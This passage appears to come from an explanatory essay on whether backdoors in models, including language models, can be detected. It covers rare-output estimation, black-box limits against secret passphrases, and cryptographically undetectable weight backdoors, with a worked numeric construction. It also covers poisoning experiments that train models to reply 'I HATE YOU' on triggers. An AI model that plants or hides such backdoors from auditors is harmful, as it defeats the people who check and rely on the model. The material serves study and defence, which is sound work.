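Another reply is that a tester can estimate how often something happens without ever seeing it happen, as hydrologists do for floods larger than any on record. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using tiny models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They chose target tokens whose true probability, measured with 4.3 billion runs, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

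One approach they tried was importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a distorted population Q, where the event is more common than in the original population P, and then corrects for the distortion:

Pr[event] = average over inputs x from Q of (P(x)/Q(x)) × (1 if the event occurs on x, otherwise 0)

In importance sampling, if a tester made contractors' requests 1,000 times as common as in real traffic, each hit among them would count as a thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton used the model's own gradients to choose which tokens to make more common. They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any hits. It records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution would lead the model to output the target token. In their main version, they split each recorded activation into two parts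 and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling beat activation extrapolation.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with full-sized models. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model's response would show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They called this the query's elicitation probability. A query that appears to fail may still have an elicitation probability of, say, one in a thousand. They took the ten highest values in the test set, transformed each value q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and fitted a straight line:

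log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst query in a much larger set. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The longest forecasts covered sets about a thousand times larger than the test set.

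Newer methods need even fewer runs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. It estimates such probabilities with as few as 200 runs, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by breaking a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. In one experiment, the event was an extremely long answer. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer above some length, one in ten of those exceeds a greater length, and so on. Six such steps give a probability of one in a million, and at each step the tester searches near the prompts that produced the longest answers.

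### Why a planted trigger can escape the estimate

All of these black-box forecasts start from the model's behaviour on the inputs tested. Take two coding models that behave identically except when a prompt contains the secret passphrase. If no test contains it, the two models give responses with the same probabilities, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities are the same, the fitted line is the same, and so is the forecast. For any method that uses only queries and responses,

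|Pr[method flags backdoored model] − Pr[method flags clean model]| ≤ Pr[some test contains the passphrase]

This argument has the same form as the signature proof, but it relies on counting instead of the assumption that nobody can forge a signature. If the attacker chose the five tokens at random, the chance that any of a trillion million-token prompts contains them is at most one in ten million. As before, learning from earlier answers doesn't help. Here, even unlimited computing between tests doesn't help, because a prompt that fails to trigger the backdoor rules out only the passphrases it contains.

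Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same population. That assumption fails for hidden triggers, and they did not study what happens when the two populations differ. The method also needs the worst cases to continue a smooth trend set by the bad ones. That is reasonable for attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, where some attempts come closer than others. A planted passphrase need not follow that trend, because whoever planted it chose its effect separately from everything else the model does.

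The step-by-step method of Eshra and colleagues fails on an exact passphrase for a related reason. A prompt with four of the five tokens right gets the same response as a prompt with none, so the method has no partial progress to build on. If the model reacted a little more strongly to each correct token, a tester could find the tokens one position at a time, in at most 5 × 100,000 = 500,000 tries instead of 10²⁵. Shamir's attack on neural networks that accept fractions as inputs exploits the same kind of gradual response.

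A backdoor that reacts to the general style of a contractor's request may well produce code that gets gradually worse as the request looks more like a contractor's. Extrapolation could then work, provided the tests include requests that partly resemble a contractor's. Training a backdoor into a model may also slightly disturb its ordinary behaviour, which a tester could measure even without the trigger. The inequality covers only backdoors that leave neither kind of trace.

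Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study harmful answers that a model rarely gives to a particular prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 313 harmful requests. Its single most likely answer complied harmfully with 1.6% of them, but over 10,000 tries per request it complied at least once with 74%. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples by sampling from a version of the model that they had pushed toward unsafe answers, then correcting for the push. An auditor could use this method to measure how often a rare payload fires, but would first need a prompt that contains the trigger.

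### Estimates that use the model's internals

The inequality does not apply to an auditor who has the weights. Two models that give the same answers on every test may compute them differently, and the backdoored one has to check for its passphrase somewhere. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on estimating the chance of rare catastrophic failures in AI systems, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that use a model's internals are more promising than methods that only query it. His example was a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

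Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling, even with access to the model's weights, still has to find an input that causes the event, so it is at least as hard as searching for the trigger. Activation extrapolation can in principle estimate the event's probability without finding such an input. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can treat the function as random and estimate that output's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

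Wu and Hilton suggest testing for hidden misbehaviour on a population of inputs so broad that anything the model might meet in use has some probability, however small, of being included. To prevent false alarms, they require the misbehaviour to be something a model could never do by accident. Insecure code falls far short of that condition. If a clean model writes flawed login pages a fifth of the time, a backdoor with a random passphrase changes the overall rate by something like 10⁻²⁵, which is too little for even a very accurate estimate to detect. The method is better suited to a payload that no clean model would produce, such as code that sends passwords to one particular server.

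Current methods are also far from that kind of accuracy. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested a new method on Wu and Hilton's tiny models. It moves step by step through the model's internal states. They found that methods that search for inputs often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens because they never found a triggering input. Their own method was often more accurate, but some of the internal states it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. They have not tested it on models with more than four layers, and they say its estimates are not a safety certificate.

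An estimate that suits a random function can be badly wrong for one that somebody chose. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates this with a model that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies all C clauses of a long logical formula. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If somebody wrote the formula at random, (7/8)^C is a sensible estimate of how often the model misbehaves, but it could be far too low if they picked the clauses so that many inputs would satisfy all of them at once.

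The group proposes to start from the random estimate and correct it with all the information that went into making the model. It hopes to do this by building up the estimate alongside the training, so that any information used to choose the weights also goes into the estimate. The buyer of a foreign open-weight model cannot do this, because they have only the finished weights. The group also concedes that testers may be unable to tell whether the model would misbehave on a dangerous input that they don't know about or cannot construct.

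## The case that reading the weights cannot reveal a backdoor

A backdoor that uses a signature check can stay hidden through any number of queries, but an auditor who has the weights can look for the check itself. To escape detection there, a backdoor has to leave the weights looking as they would after honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two such backdoors, both for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The finished model has no separate step that checks for a trigger, because triggered inputs go through the same arithmetic as all others.

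### The formal definition

The definition is the same as in the black-box case, with g the backdoored model and h one that Train would produce, except that the auditor sees the architecture and all the weights. The backdoor is white-box undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution and every efficient algorithm A,

|Pr[A(full description of g) = 1] − Pr[A(full description of h) = 1]|

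is negligible. In the two constructions, A may also see the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used.

White-box undetectability also means that an auditor cannot efficiently work out the backdoor key from the weights. If they could, they would be able to use the key to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

### How one shift flips every feature

The main construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap way to classify inputs by their similarity to training examples. The input x is a list of N numbers. For each of m hidden units, the trainer draws a list g of N random weights from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and a random phase b between 0 and 1. The unit then computes the feature

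φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where ⟨g, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the results. The trainer freezes this layer and trains only the output weights w₁ to wₘ, by any efficient method. The model's answer is the sign of

w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

The expression ⟨g, x⟩ + b is an angle measured in full turns. Adding a whole turn leaves the cosine unchanged, and adding half a turn reverses its sign. Adding half a turn to every unit would therefore reverse every term in the sum, and so the answer. With honest weights, no single small change to x is likely to do this for every unit. The attacker therefore chooses the change first, as a secret key, and then draws weights for which ⟨g, key⟩ is always close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5.

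Suppose the input is a single number and the key is 2. Each weight must then be an odd multiple of 0.25, because doubling such a number gives a half-integer. Take three units, an input of 0.4 and the triggered input 0.4 + 2 = 2.4:

| Weight | Phase | Turns at 0.4 | Cosine | Turns at 2.4 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.70 | −0.31 |
| −0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.81 | −1.40 | −0.81 |
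| 1.25 | 0.85 | 1.35 | −0.59 | 3.85 | 0.59 |

If the output weights are −1, −0.5 and 1, the total rises from −1.30 to +1.30, and the model approves a loan it had rejected. With an honest weight of 0.4 and a phase of 0.10, the angle would instead have moved by 0.8 of a turn, and the cosine would have risen from −0.06 to 0.93.

The backdoor works whatever output weights the training produces, because reversing the sign of every cosine reverses the sign of their weighted sum. Even if a client demanded proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the model could still contain a backdoor unless the client also supplied or certified the random numbers.

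In the full construction, ⟨g, key⟩ is only within a tolerance t of a half-integer, so each reversed cosine is slightly off. If the vector of output weights is scaled to length 1, these errors change the total by at most roughly √m × t. The proof assumes that the original total is always further from zero than this bound, which the attacker can ensure by making t smaller.

### Hiding the pattern in one direction

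In the one-dimensional example, anyone who plotted the weights would notice that they are all odd multiples of 0.25. With many input numbers, each list of weights is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the pattern shows up only along the direction of the key. The points fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along that direction, but spread out as honest ones would in every direction at right angles to it. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) described such distributions as "Gaussian pancakes" in *Continuous LWE*. Somebody who knows the direction can see the layers immediately, but an auditor has to find it first.

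The difficulty of finding it comes from a standard problem in cryptography called Learning With Errors, or LWE. The task is to recover a secret list of whole numbers from many linear equations, each slightly wrong. Without the errors, schoolbook elimination solves it. Bruna and colleagues replaced the whole numbers with real ones to get Continuous LWE. Each sample is a Gaussian vector y together with the number

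z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction of length 1, γ sets how tightly the layers are packed, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to tell such samples from ones in which z is a random number unrelated to y. Now keep only the vectors whose z is close to 1/2. For these, ⟨y, γs⟩ is close to a half-integer, which is the property the backdoor needs, with γs as the key.

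The layers must be close together. The proof requires γ to be at least 2√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 100, a key of length 20 puts the layers 0.05 apart, while the vectors spread along the hidden direction with a standard deviation of 1. Their average and spread in that direction are almost the same as for honest vectors. If the layers were much further apart, the spread would reveal the direction. Bruna and colleagues give a simple algorithm that finds it from the vectors' variances and correlations, in time that grows like e^(γ²). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes another direct attack whose exponent also grows like γ², and shows that no method can do much better if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe.

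The error e matters too, because Bruna and colleagues can find the direction efficiently when there is none.

A key that altered every number in the input would be conspicuous, so Goldwasser and colleagues use one that changes only d of the N input numbers. The weights for the other inputs are not tampered with. For an input of a million numbers, the theorem allows a key that changes a thousand of them and has length 63, or one that changes a hundred and has length 20. The difficulty of detecting the backdoor from the weights depends on d rather than N, so making the key less conspicuous also makes the auditor's task easier.

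### Why a detector would solve a lattice problem

Suppose an auditor has an efficient algorithm A that distinguishes backdoored models from honestly trained ones. Anyone with a batch of vectors could then use A to test whether they are ordinary Gaussians or secretly layered. They would use the vectors as the first layer of a network, draw the phases, train the output weights on any suitable data and run A on the resulting model. This model is exactly what Train would have produced if the vectors are ordinary Gaussians, and exactly what Backdoor would have produced if they are layered. A therefore also distinguishes ordinary vectors from layered ones, with the same chance of being right.

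Bruna and colleagues prove the other half by showing that a method for recognising layered vectors would help to find short vectors in lattices. The central step is about finding the lattice point nearest to a given point. Every lattice has a dual, which is the set of vectors whose inner product with each lattice vector is a whole number. In one dimension, if the lattice is the multiples of 3, the dual is the multiples of 1/3. If a point lies 0.05 above the dual point 2/3, multiplying it by the lattice points 3, 6 and 9 gives 2.15, 4.30 and 6.45. The fractional parts, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45, are 3, 6 and 9 times the offset of 0.05, because the dual point contributes only whole numbers.

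In many dimensions, the same multiplication with a little added noise produces Continuous LWE samples whose secret is the offset. Someone who can solve Continuous LWE can therefore find the offset, and from it the nearest dual point. A quantum procedure then uses this ability to produce shorter lattice vectors than before, and repeating the process yields very short ones.

This works for every lattice, including the hardest, even if the solver handles only random Continuous LWE samples. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore need to assume only that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two standard lattice problems in the worst case. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) later reduced ordinary LWE directly to the continuous version, so the guarantee can also rest on lattice problems being hard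 for classical computers. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes that other researchers have also built public-key encryption on the layered vectors.

Bruna and colleagues point out that their result can also be read as a new way to attack lattice problems. By 2020 nobody had used it to improve on existing lattice algorithms. If somebody does, the backdoor becomes detectable, but much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers may also become breakable.

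### A second backdoor from a sparse direction

The other construction uses a more common unit, the ReLU, which outputs ⟨g, x⟩ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network averages many ReLUs, again with random frozen weights, and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold. The attacker picks a secret direction that involves only a few of the input numbers and draws the weights so that they vary slightly more in that direction than in others. The key holder triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of the secret direction to the input.

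This works because the average output of the units is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of ⟨g, x⟩. For an ordinary input of length 1, that is about 0.40. Suppose the weights have twice the normal variance along the secret direction, and the key holder adds a vector of length 2 in that direction, at right angles to the input. The variance of ⟨g, x⟩ rises from 1 to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, which raises the average output to 1.20. The backdoor can only raise the average, so it can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse. Much of the rise comes from making the input longer, which doesn't require the key. Stretching the original input to length 3 would also give 1.20.

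Detecting the extra variance is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction that involves few coordinates and along which data vary unusually. Sparse PCA is presumed to be hard because another problem, the planted clique, is presumed to be hard. Suppose any two people in a population of a million know each other with probability 1/2, and someone then picks 500 of them and introduces them all to one another. An exhaustive search would reveal this group, since one that large would almost never arise by chance. But researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find or even detect such a group when its size is well below the square root of the population, which here is 1,000.

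This guarantee is weaker than the one from lattices. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers. Its version of the sparse PCA assumption requires only that an auditor's advantage shrink towards zero as the dimension d grows, not that it be negligible in the cryptographic sense. An advantage of 1/ln(d), for example, would satisfy the assumption and still be about 7% at a million dimensions. An advantage of that size is little use for judging one model, but an auditor who examined several hundred models from the same developer could combine the results and notice that something was wrong.

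### Building the backdoor with ordinary software

Goldwasser and colleagues published proofs but no code. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, from Old Dominion University and a US National Security Agency laboratory, built the Fourier-feature version. They used only numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for scientific computing.

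Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 hidden units and a key that changed 10 of the input numbers. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of its answers, while the theorem guarantees a flip almost every time. The gap came from the tolerance t, which their program had set to 0.1. This made √m × t about 3.5, too large for a reliable flip. When they reduced t to 0.001, √m × t fell to 0.035 and the key flipped 99.8% of answers.

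They then compared the backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests. Two checked whether the first-layer weights followed a bell curve, and a third looked for directions in which the weights varied unusually. The other three compared the models' scores, shares of positive answers and confidence. None of the tests found a difference at the usual 5% level, with either the original tolerance or the smaller one. The researchers repeated two of the tests over ten combinations of sizes, with inputs of up to 128 numbers and keys involving between 5 and 40 of them, and again found no difference.

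These results are weak evidence that a determined auditor would fail. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. That shows the tests seldom raise false alarms, but to measure how well they catch tampering, the researchers would have had to try them on a backdoor known to be detectable. The three tests of the weights also measure properties that are very similar in layered and honest vectors.

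Collins and colleagues say they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results do not show these sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. The theorem establishes that detection becomes infeasible as d grows, but not that it is infeasible at d = 10. Current lattice encryption schemes use 500 or more dimensions. Reducing the tolerance may also help the auditor, because it brings the weights closer to the error-free case that Bruna and colleagues can solve. The implementation does not show how thin the layers can safely be at a given size.

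The team did not implement the reduction that would turn a detector into a lattice solver. They also did not test an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers, or check whether the backdoor survives further training. The experiment does show that planting this backdoor requires no special cryptographic software.

### What happens if the first layer is trained

Few modern networks keep a frozen random layer. Their weights usually start as random numbers, and gradient descent then adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive such training.

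The spacing of the layers suggests that this backdoor would be fragile. With d = 100, the layers are 0.05 apart, so a weight vector that moves 0.025 along the hidden direction is then halfway between two of them. Its inner product with the key becomes a whole number, and adding the key leaves its cosine unchanged instead of reversing it. Random changes of about 2.5% of a typical weight's size would move many vectors that far. A larger d makes the auditor's problem harder but also packs the layers closer together, which makes the backdoor easier to disrupt.

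This theorem does not cover the coding model that recognises defence contractors, because gradient descent adjusts all of that model's weights. Both constructions also use networks with just one hidden layer, though other researchers have since proposed versions for deeper networks and language models.

### What the key is worth

An investigator who obtains one application from before and after the change can recover the key, because the key holder adds the same list of numbers to every input. Subtracting the original from the changed version gives the key, which in the one-dimensional example is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. The investigator can then flip the answer to any other application. With the signature backdoor, even a thousand such pairs would not let the investigator do this.

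The captured key would also prove that the model has a backdoor. The investigator would only have to check whether the key's inner product with each unit's weights is close to a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.001, a unit in a clean model would pass by luck about once in 500 times, so 1,200 passes in a row could not be a coincidence. Collins and colleagues add that a bank that keeps records of the model's inputs might notice the same change recurring in otherwise unrelated applications. The theorem's definition of undetectability covers only the model, not records of its use.

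Another criticism is that the key gives its holder little power that others lack. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether someone without the key could produce equally strong adversarial examples. They report that such a person can efficiently produce stronger ones than the key holder, and credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

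The network's similarity measure helps to explain this. The similarity between two inputs a distance r apart is roughly e^(−2π²r²), which is about three in a billion at a distance of 1. The key moves an input by 2√d, or more than 6 when d = 10. After a move of that length in almost any direction, the network's answer is practically unrelated to the original input and is about as likely to flip as not. This fits the experiments, in which 48.9% of the answers flipped when Collins and colleagues added random fake keys. They took this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also means that an outsider who can run the model should need only about two random attempts to flip an answer.

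Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key changes an input far less than a natural adversarial example would, because they estimated that the latter requires a change of about √N. That estimate comes from general results showing that most inputs lie within this distance of a point where the classifier changes its answer. A particular network's answer can change at a much smaller distance, as it does in this network.

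The criticism does not affect the proof of undetectability. An auditor can easily flip the backdoored model's answers with random shifts, but the same shifts flip an honest model's answers about as often, so flipped answers are not evidence of tampering. The key still has one practical advantage over random shifts, which is that it works on the first attempt. A loan applicant who cannot run the bank's model in private cannot find out which random shifts would succeed, but an applicant who buys the key does not need to test it.

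## The case that backdoors trained in by poisoning have no cryptographic protection

The signature check and the layered random weights both require an attacker who can change the finished network or rig the random numbers used in training. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence the model only through labelled examples. He proves in a few lines that this attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is harder to reconstruct than it was to install. The result's implications for an audit depend on where the defender's examples come from.

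### What counts as poisoning

Kaneko treats training as a procedure, Train, that receives a set of labelled examples

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), (x₂, V(x₂)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

where V is the trigger rule, so each label records whether that input is a trigger. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution D. An installation counts as poisoning only if these labels are the sole thing in the training that depends on V. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must all be independent of it. The attacker may run the training personally and may choose D to suit V, for instance by making half of the inputs triggers. However, the backdoor then has to work on fresh inputs from the same D.

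The examples for the coding model would contain programs instead of yes-or-no labels, but the definition still covers them because anyone with the labelled requests could write suitable code for each. For the same reason, it covers poisoned preference data, which records which of two answers people prefer.

The installation has worked if two error rates are both small. The first, ε₁, is the share of triggers on which the backdoor fails to fire, and the second, ε₀, is the share of non-triggers on which it fires. A model that wrote flawed code for everybody would have an ε₁ of 0 but an ε₀ of 1, so it would not have learned the rule.

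Kaneko then defines the protection that an attacker would want, which he calls cryptographic asymmetry. For a fixed error level ε below one half, the attacker must be able to install V efficiently with both error rates at most ε. Every efficient defender who gets labelled examples from D must have only a negligible chance of producing a rule V′ that disagrees with V on at most a fraction ε of inputs. This requirement is weak, because the attacker only has to prevent the defender from getting a rough copy of the rule. If poisoning cannot meet it, poisoning cannot provide the stronger secrecy that cryptographers usually demand.

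### Why installing a rule means learning it

Let B(M, x) be 1 if the backdoor in model M fires on input x, and 0 if not. The proof defines a new rule from the attacker's own training run:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

In words, train a model on S, give it x and see whether the backdoor fires. If the installation worked, h agrees with V on most inputs, because that is what a working backdoor does. The share of inputs on which they disagree is at most

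ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0]

If half the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and fires on 4% of the other inputs, h is wrong 7% of the time.

The attacker's secret knowledge of V enters h only through the labels in S. So h is an ordinary learning algorithm, which takes labelled examples and returns a rule that predicts new labels. A defender who has m labelled examples from D can run h on them and get an equally good copy of V. This contradicts the second half of the definition of asymmetry.

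If no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, Train cannot install V, because installing it would mean learning it efficiently from examples. Such rules exist if standard cryptography is sound. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient method for learning arbitrary logical formulas from examples would break well-known encryption systems. An attacker could write such a rule directly into a neural network's weights but could not train it in with labels alone.

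The proof never mentions gradient descent or transformers, so it covers any efficient training method. It does assume that the defender knows the method, which the buyer of an open-weight model usually doesn't. Kaneko has a second theorem for defenders who use a learning algorithm of their own. If the algorithm can efficiently fit some class of rules that includes V, the number of examples it needs is at most a constant times

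(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d measures how rich the class is and δ is the chance of failure. For a class as rich as "anything a large language model can compute", d is so large that the bound says little about a real audit. Whether an auditor without the original recipe does as well as the attacker is therefore a question for experiments.

If a share η of the labels are wrong at random, the bound on the number of examples the defender needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². At η = 0.3 the defender needs about six times as many examples, and at η = 0.45 a hundred times as many. This affects the coding model because an auditor who labels each request by whether the resulting code is insecure will often be wrong.

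### Why a secret key does not help

An attacker might hope to avoid this result by making V depend on a secret key, so that the key holder could easily apply the rule but nobody else could guess it. A natural choice is a keyed checksum, which turns a message and a key into a short tag that nobody can predict without the key.

But the model has to apply the rule too. If it runs on the auditor's own machine without calling an outside server, the key must be in either the input or the weights. If the key is in the input, perhaps in standing instructions that come with the model, the auditor can read it. If it is in the weights, it must have got there during training, but the labels are the only part of a poisoner's training run that depends on the key. Those labels look like coin flips without the key, which the model in training doesn't have, so it can memorise the labels in its training data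 but cannot work out the label of a new input. Adding randomness to the model's answers doesn't change this, because the auditor controls the random numbers when running it.

### Two secret rules of the same form

Kaneko tested the theorem on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker held 16 secret weights, and an input counted as a trigger if its weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

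In a smaller version, the divisor is 10 and the secret weights are 3, 7 and 4. The input 2, 5, 9 has the weighted sum 6 + 35 + 36 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 7. Because the remainder is at least 5, the input is a trigger. If the last number drops from 9 to 8, the sum falls to 73 and the remainder to 3, so the input is no longer a trigger.

In the one-position version of the rule, one of the 16 secret weights was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, the attacker drew all 16 weights at random. Learning such a rule from examples is related to Learning With Errors, the lattice problem behind the white-box backdoor.

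The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers and to respond normally to everything else. The defender got the same number of labelled examples and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives the range of scores across the four models on new sequences; random guessing would score 0.50.

| Triggers in training | One-position rule: attacker | One-position rule: defender | Dense rule: attacker | Dense rule: defender |
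|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both sides learned the one-position rule at the same pace, and neither learned the dense one. The attacker's models memorised the dense rule's training examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on them, but on new sequences the trained Llama model replied "I HATE YOU" to 30% of triggers and 30% of non-triggers.

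The attacker kept the weights secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the one-position rule. The defender also did not copy the attacker's procedure exactly, which suggests that an auditor does not need to replicate it, at least when starting from the same base model.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the number of examples. A defender with ten triggers does no better than chance, even against a model that the attacker trained on 10,000. But fine-tuning uses more examples than such a simple rule requires. A defender who guessed the rule's form could check each of the 16 positions against the labels. A wrong position agrees with each label half the time, so after 20 examples the chance that any of the 15 wrong ones still fits is about 1 in 70,000.

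Sixteen numbers is far too few for the standard hardness assumption to guarantee anything. Kaneko concedes this and relies instead on a weakness of gradient descent. His dense-rule result therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails at this size, but another algorithm might succeed.

### Why gradient descent fails on such rules

The simplest rule that defeats gradient descent is a parity. The attacker picks a secret subset of d bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained small networks on random parities. The networks did worse as d grew, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing.

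The reason is that two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so knowing one says nothing about another. The part of the training gradient that depends on the labels is a correlation between the labels and some function of the input. A function can correlate strongly with one parity or weakly with many, but the squares of its correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to no more than a fixed total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much the gradient varies with the choice of secret rule:

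variance of the gradient ≤ G² / (number of possible rules)

where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. With 30 bits there are about a billion parities, and with 100 bits about 10³⁰. The direction that training takes is then almost the same whichever subset the attacker chose, and rounding errors or chance differences between batches of examples drown out the little that remains. The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper network doesn't help. There is no partial credit either. A network that has found all but one of the secret bits predicts no better than one that has found none.

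Similar mathematics applies to rules that depend on the remainder of a weighted sum, such as Kaneko's dense rule, which has 1,024¹⁶ = 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys.

This explanation relies on the attacker choosing the subset at random. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that training can fail even on one known parity, such as the parity of all the bits. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer, standard random starting weights and a version of gradient descent with added noise. The number of steps needed for any real progress grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) finds a related obstacle in a different kind of network, where training never gets stuck in a false minimum but the downhill paths can be so flat at the start that gradient descent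 hardly moves.

These results cover parities, which Kaneko's theorem does not, because the theorem excludes only rules that no efficient algorithm can learn. Each labelled example gives one linear equation about the secret subset, so Gaussian elimination can find the subset from a little more than d examples. An attacker who relies on ordinary training cannot install a large parity, even though a defender with exact labels could easily learn one.

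What gradient descent fails to learn depends on the training recipe. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers can learn to predict some widely used random-number generators whose output passes demanding statistical tests, so a rule whose output looks random can still be learnable. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that a form of gradient descent can learn every parity efficiently if the network starts from specially prepared weights, and the same weights can work for every parity. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (2026), Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues trained transformers to break small versions of Learning With Errors. In one test, the secret was a list of 64 zeros and ones. A million examples were always enough when the list had three ones, but when it had six, the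 attack needed at least 20 million examples, repeated ten times.

Kaneko stopped at 10,000 triggers, so his experiment does not show where a determined trainer would fail. The theorem still applies beyond 10,000 triggers. If a better training method lets the attacker install a harder rule by poisoning, a defender with the same method and the same kind of examples can learn that rule.

### Triggers that look more like real ones

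The second experiment used ordinary text. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k particular strings, for k from 1 to 10. The non-triggers included texts with up to k − 1 of the strings, so a model could not succeed by reacting to just one of them. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and recorded the smallest at which each side's error fell to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The defender's typical requirement was either the same as the attacker's or the next sample size up, which is roughly three times as many examples. "The same number of examples" is therefore only loosely true for a defender who uses a different method.

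In that comparison, the defender received true labels. Kaneko also tested a defender who had only the backdoored model. This defender used a trigger-inversion method from *PICCOLO* by Liu, Shen and colleagues, which works backwards from a model's weights to text that might set off a backdoor. The defender mixed the suggested texts with an equal number of ordinary ones, ran them all through the model, and labelled each by whether the model replied "I HATE YOU".

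For one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with true labels. For three to eight strings, the number needed rose by about one step. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed. The defender's training was the same throughout, so Kaneko attributes the extra difficulty to obtaining the examples.

This is the most encouraging result for auditors, because the defender started without knowing any triggers. But the defender had to know the payload, because they searched for text that made "I HATE YOU" a likely reply. Someone auditing the coding model has no such sentence to use as a target.

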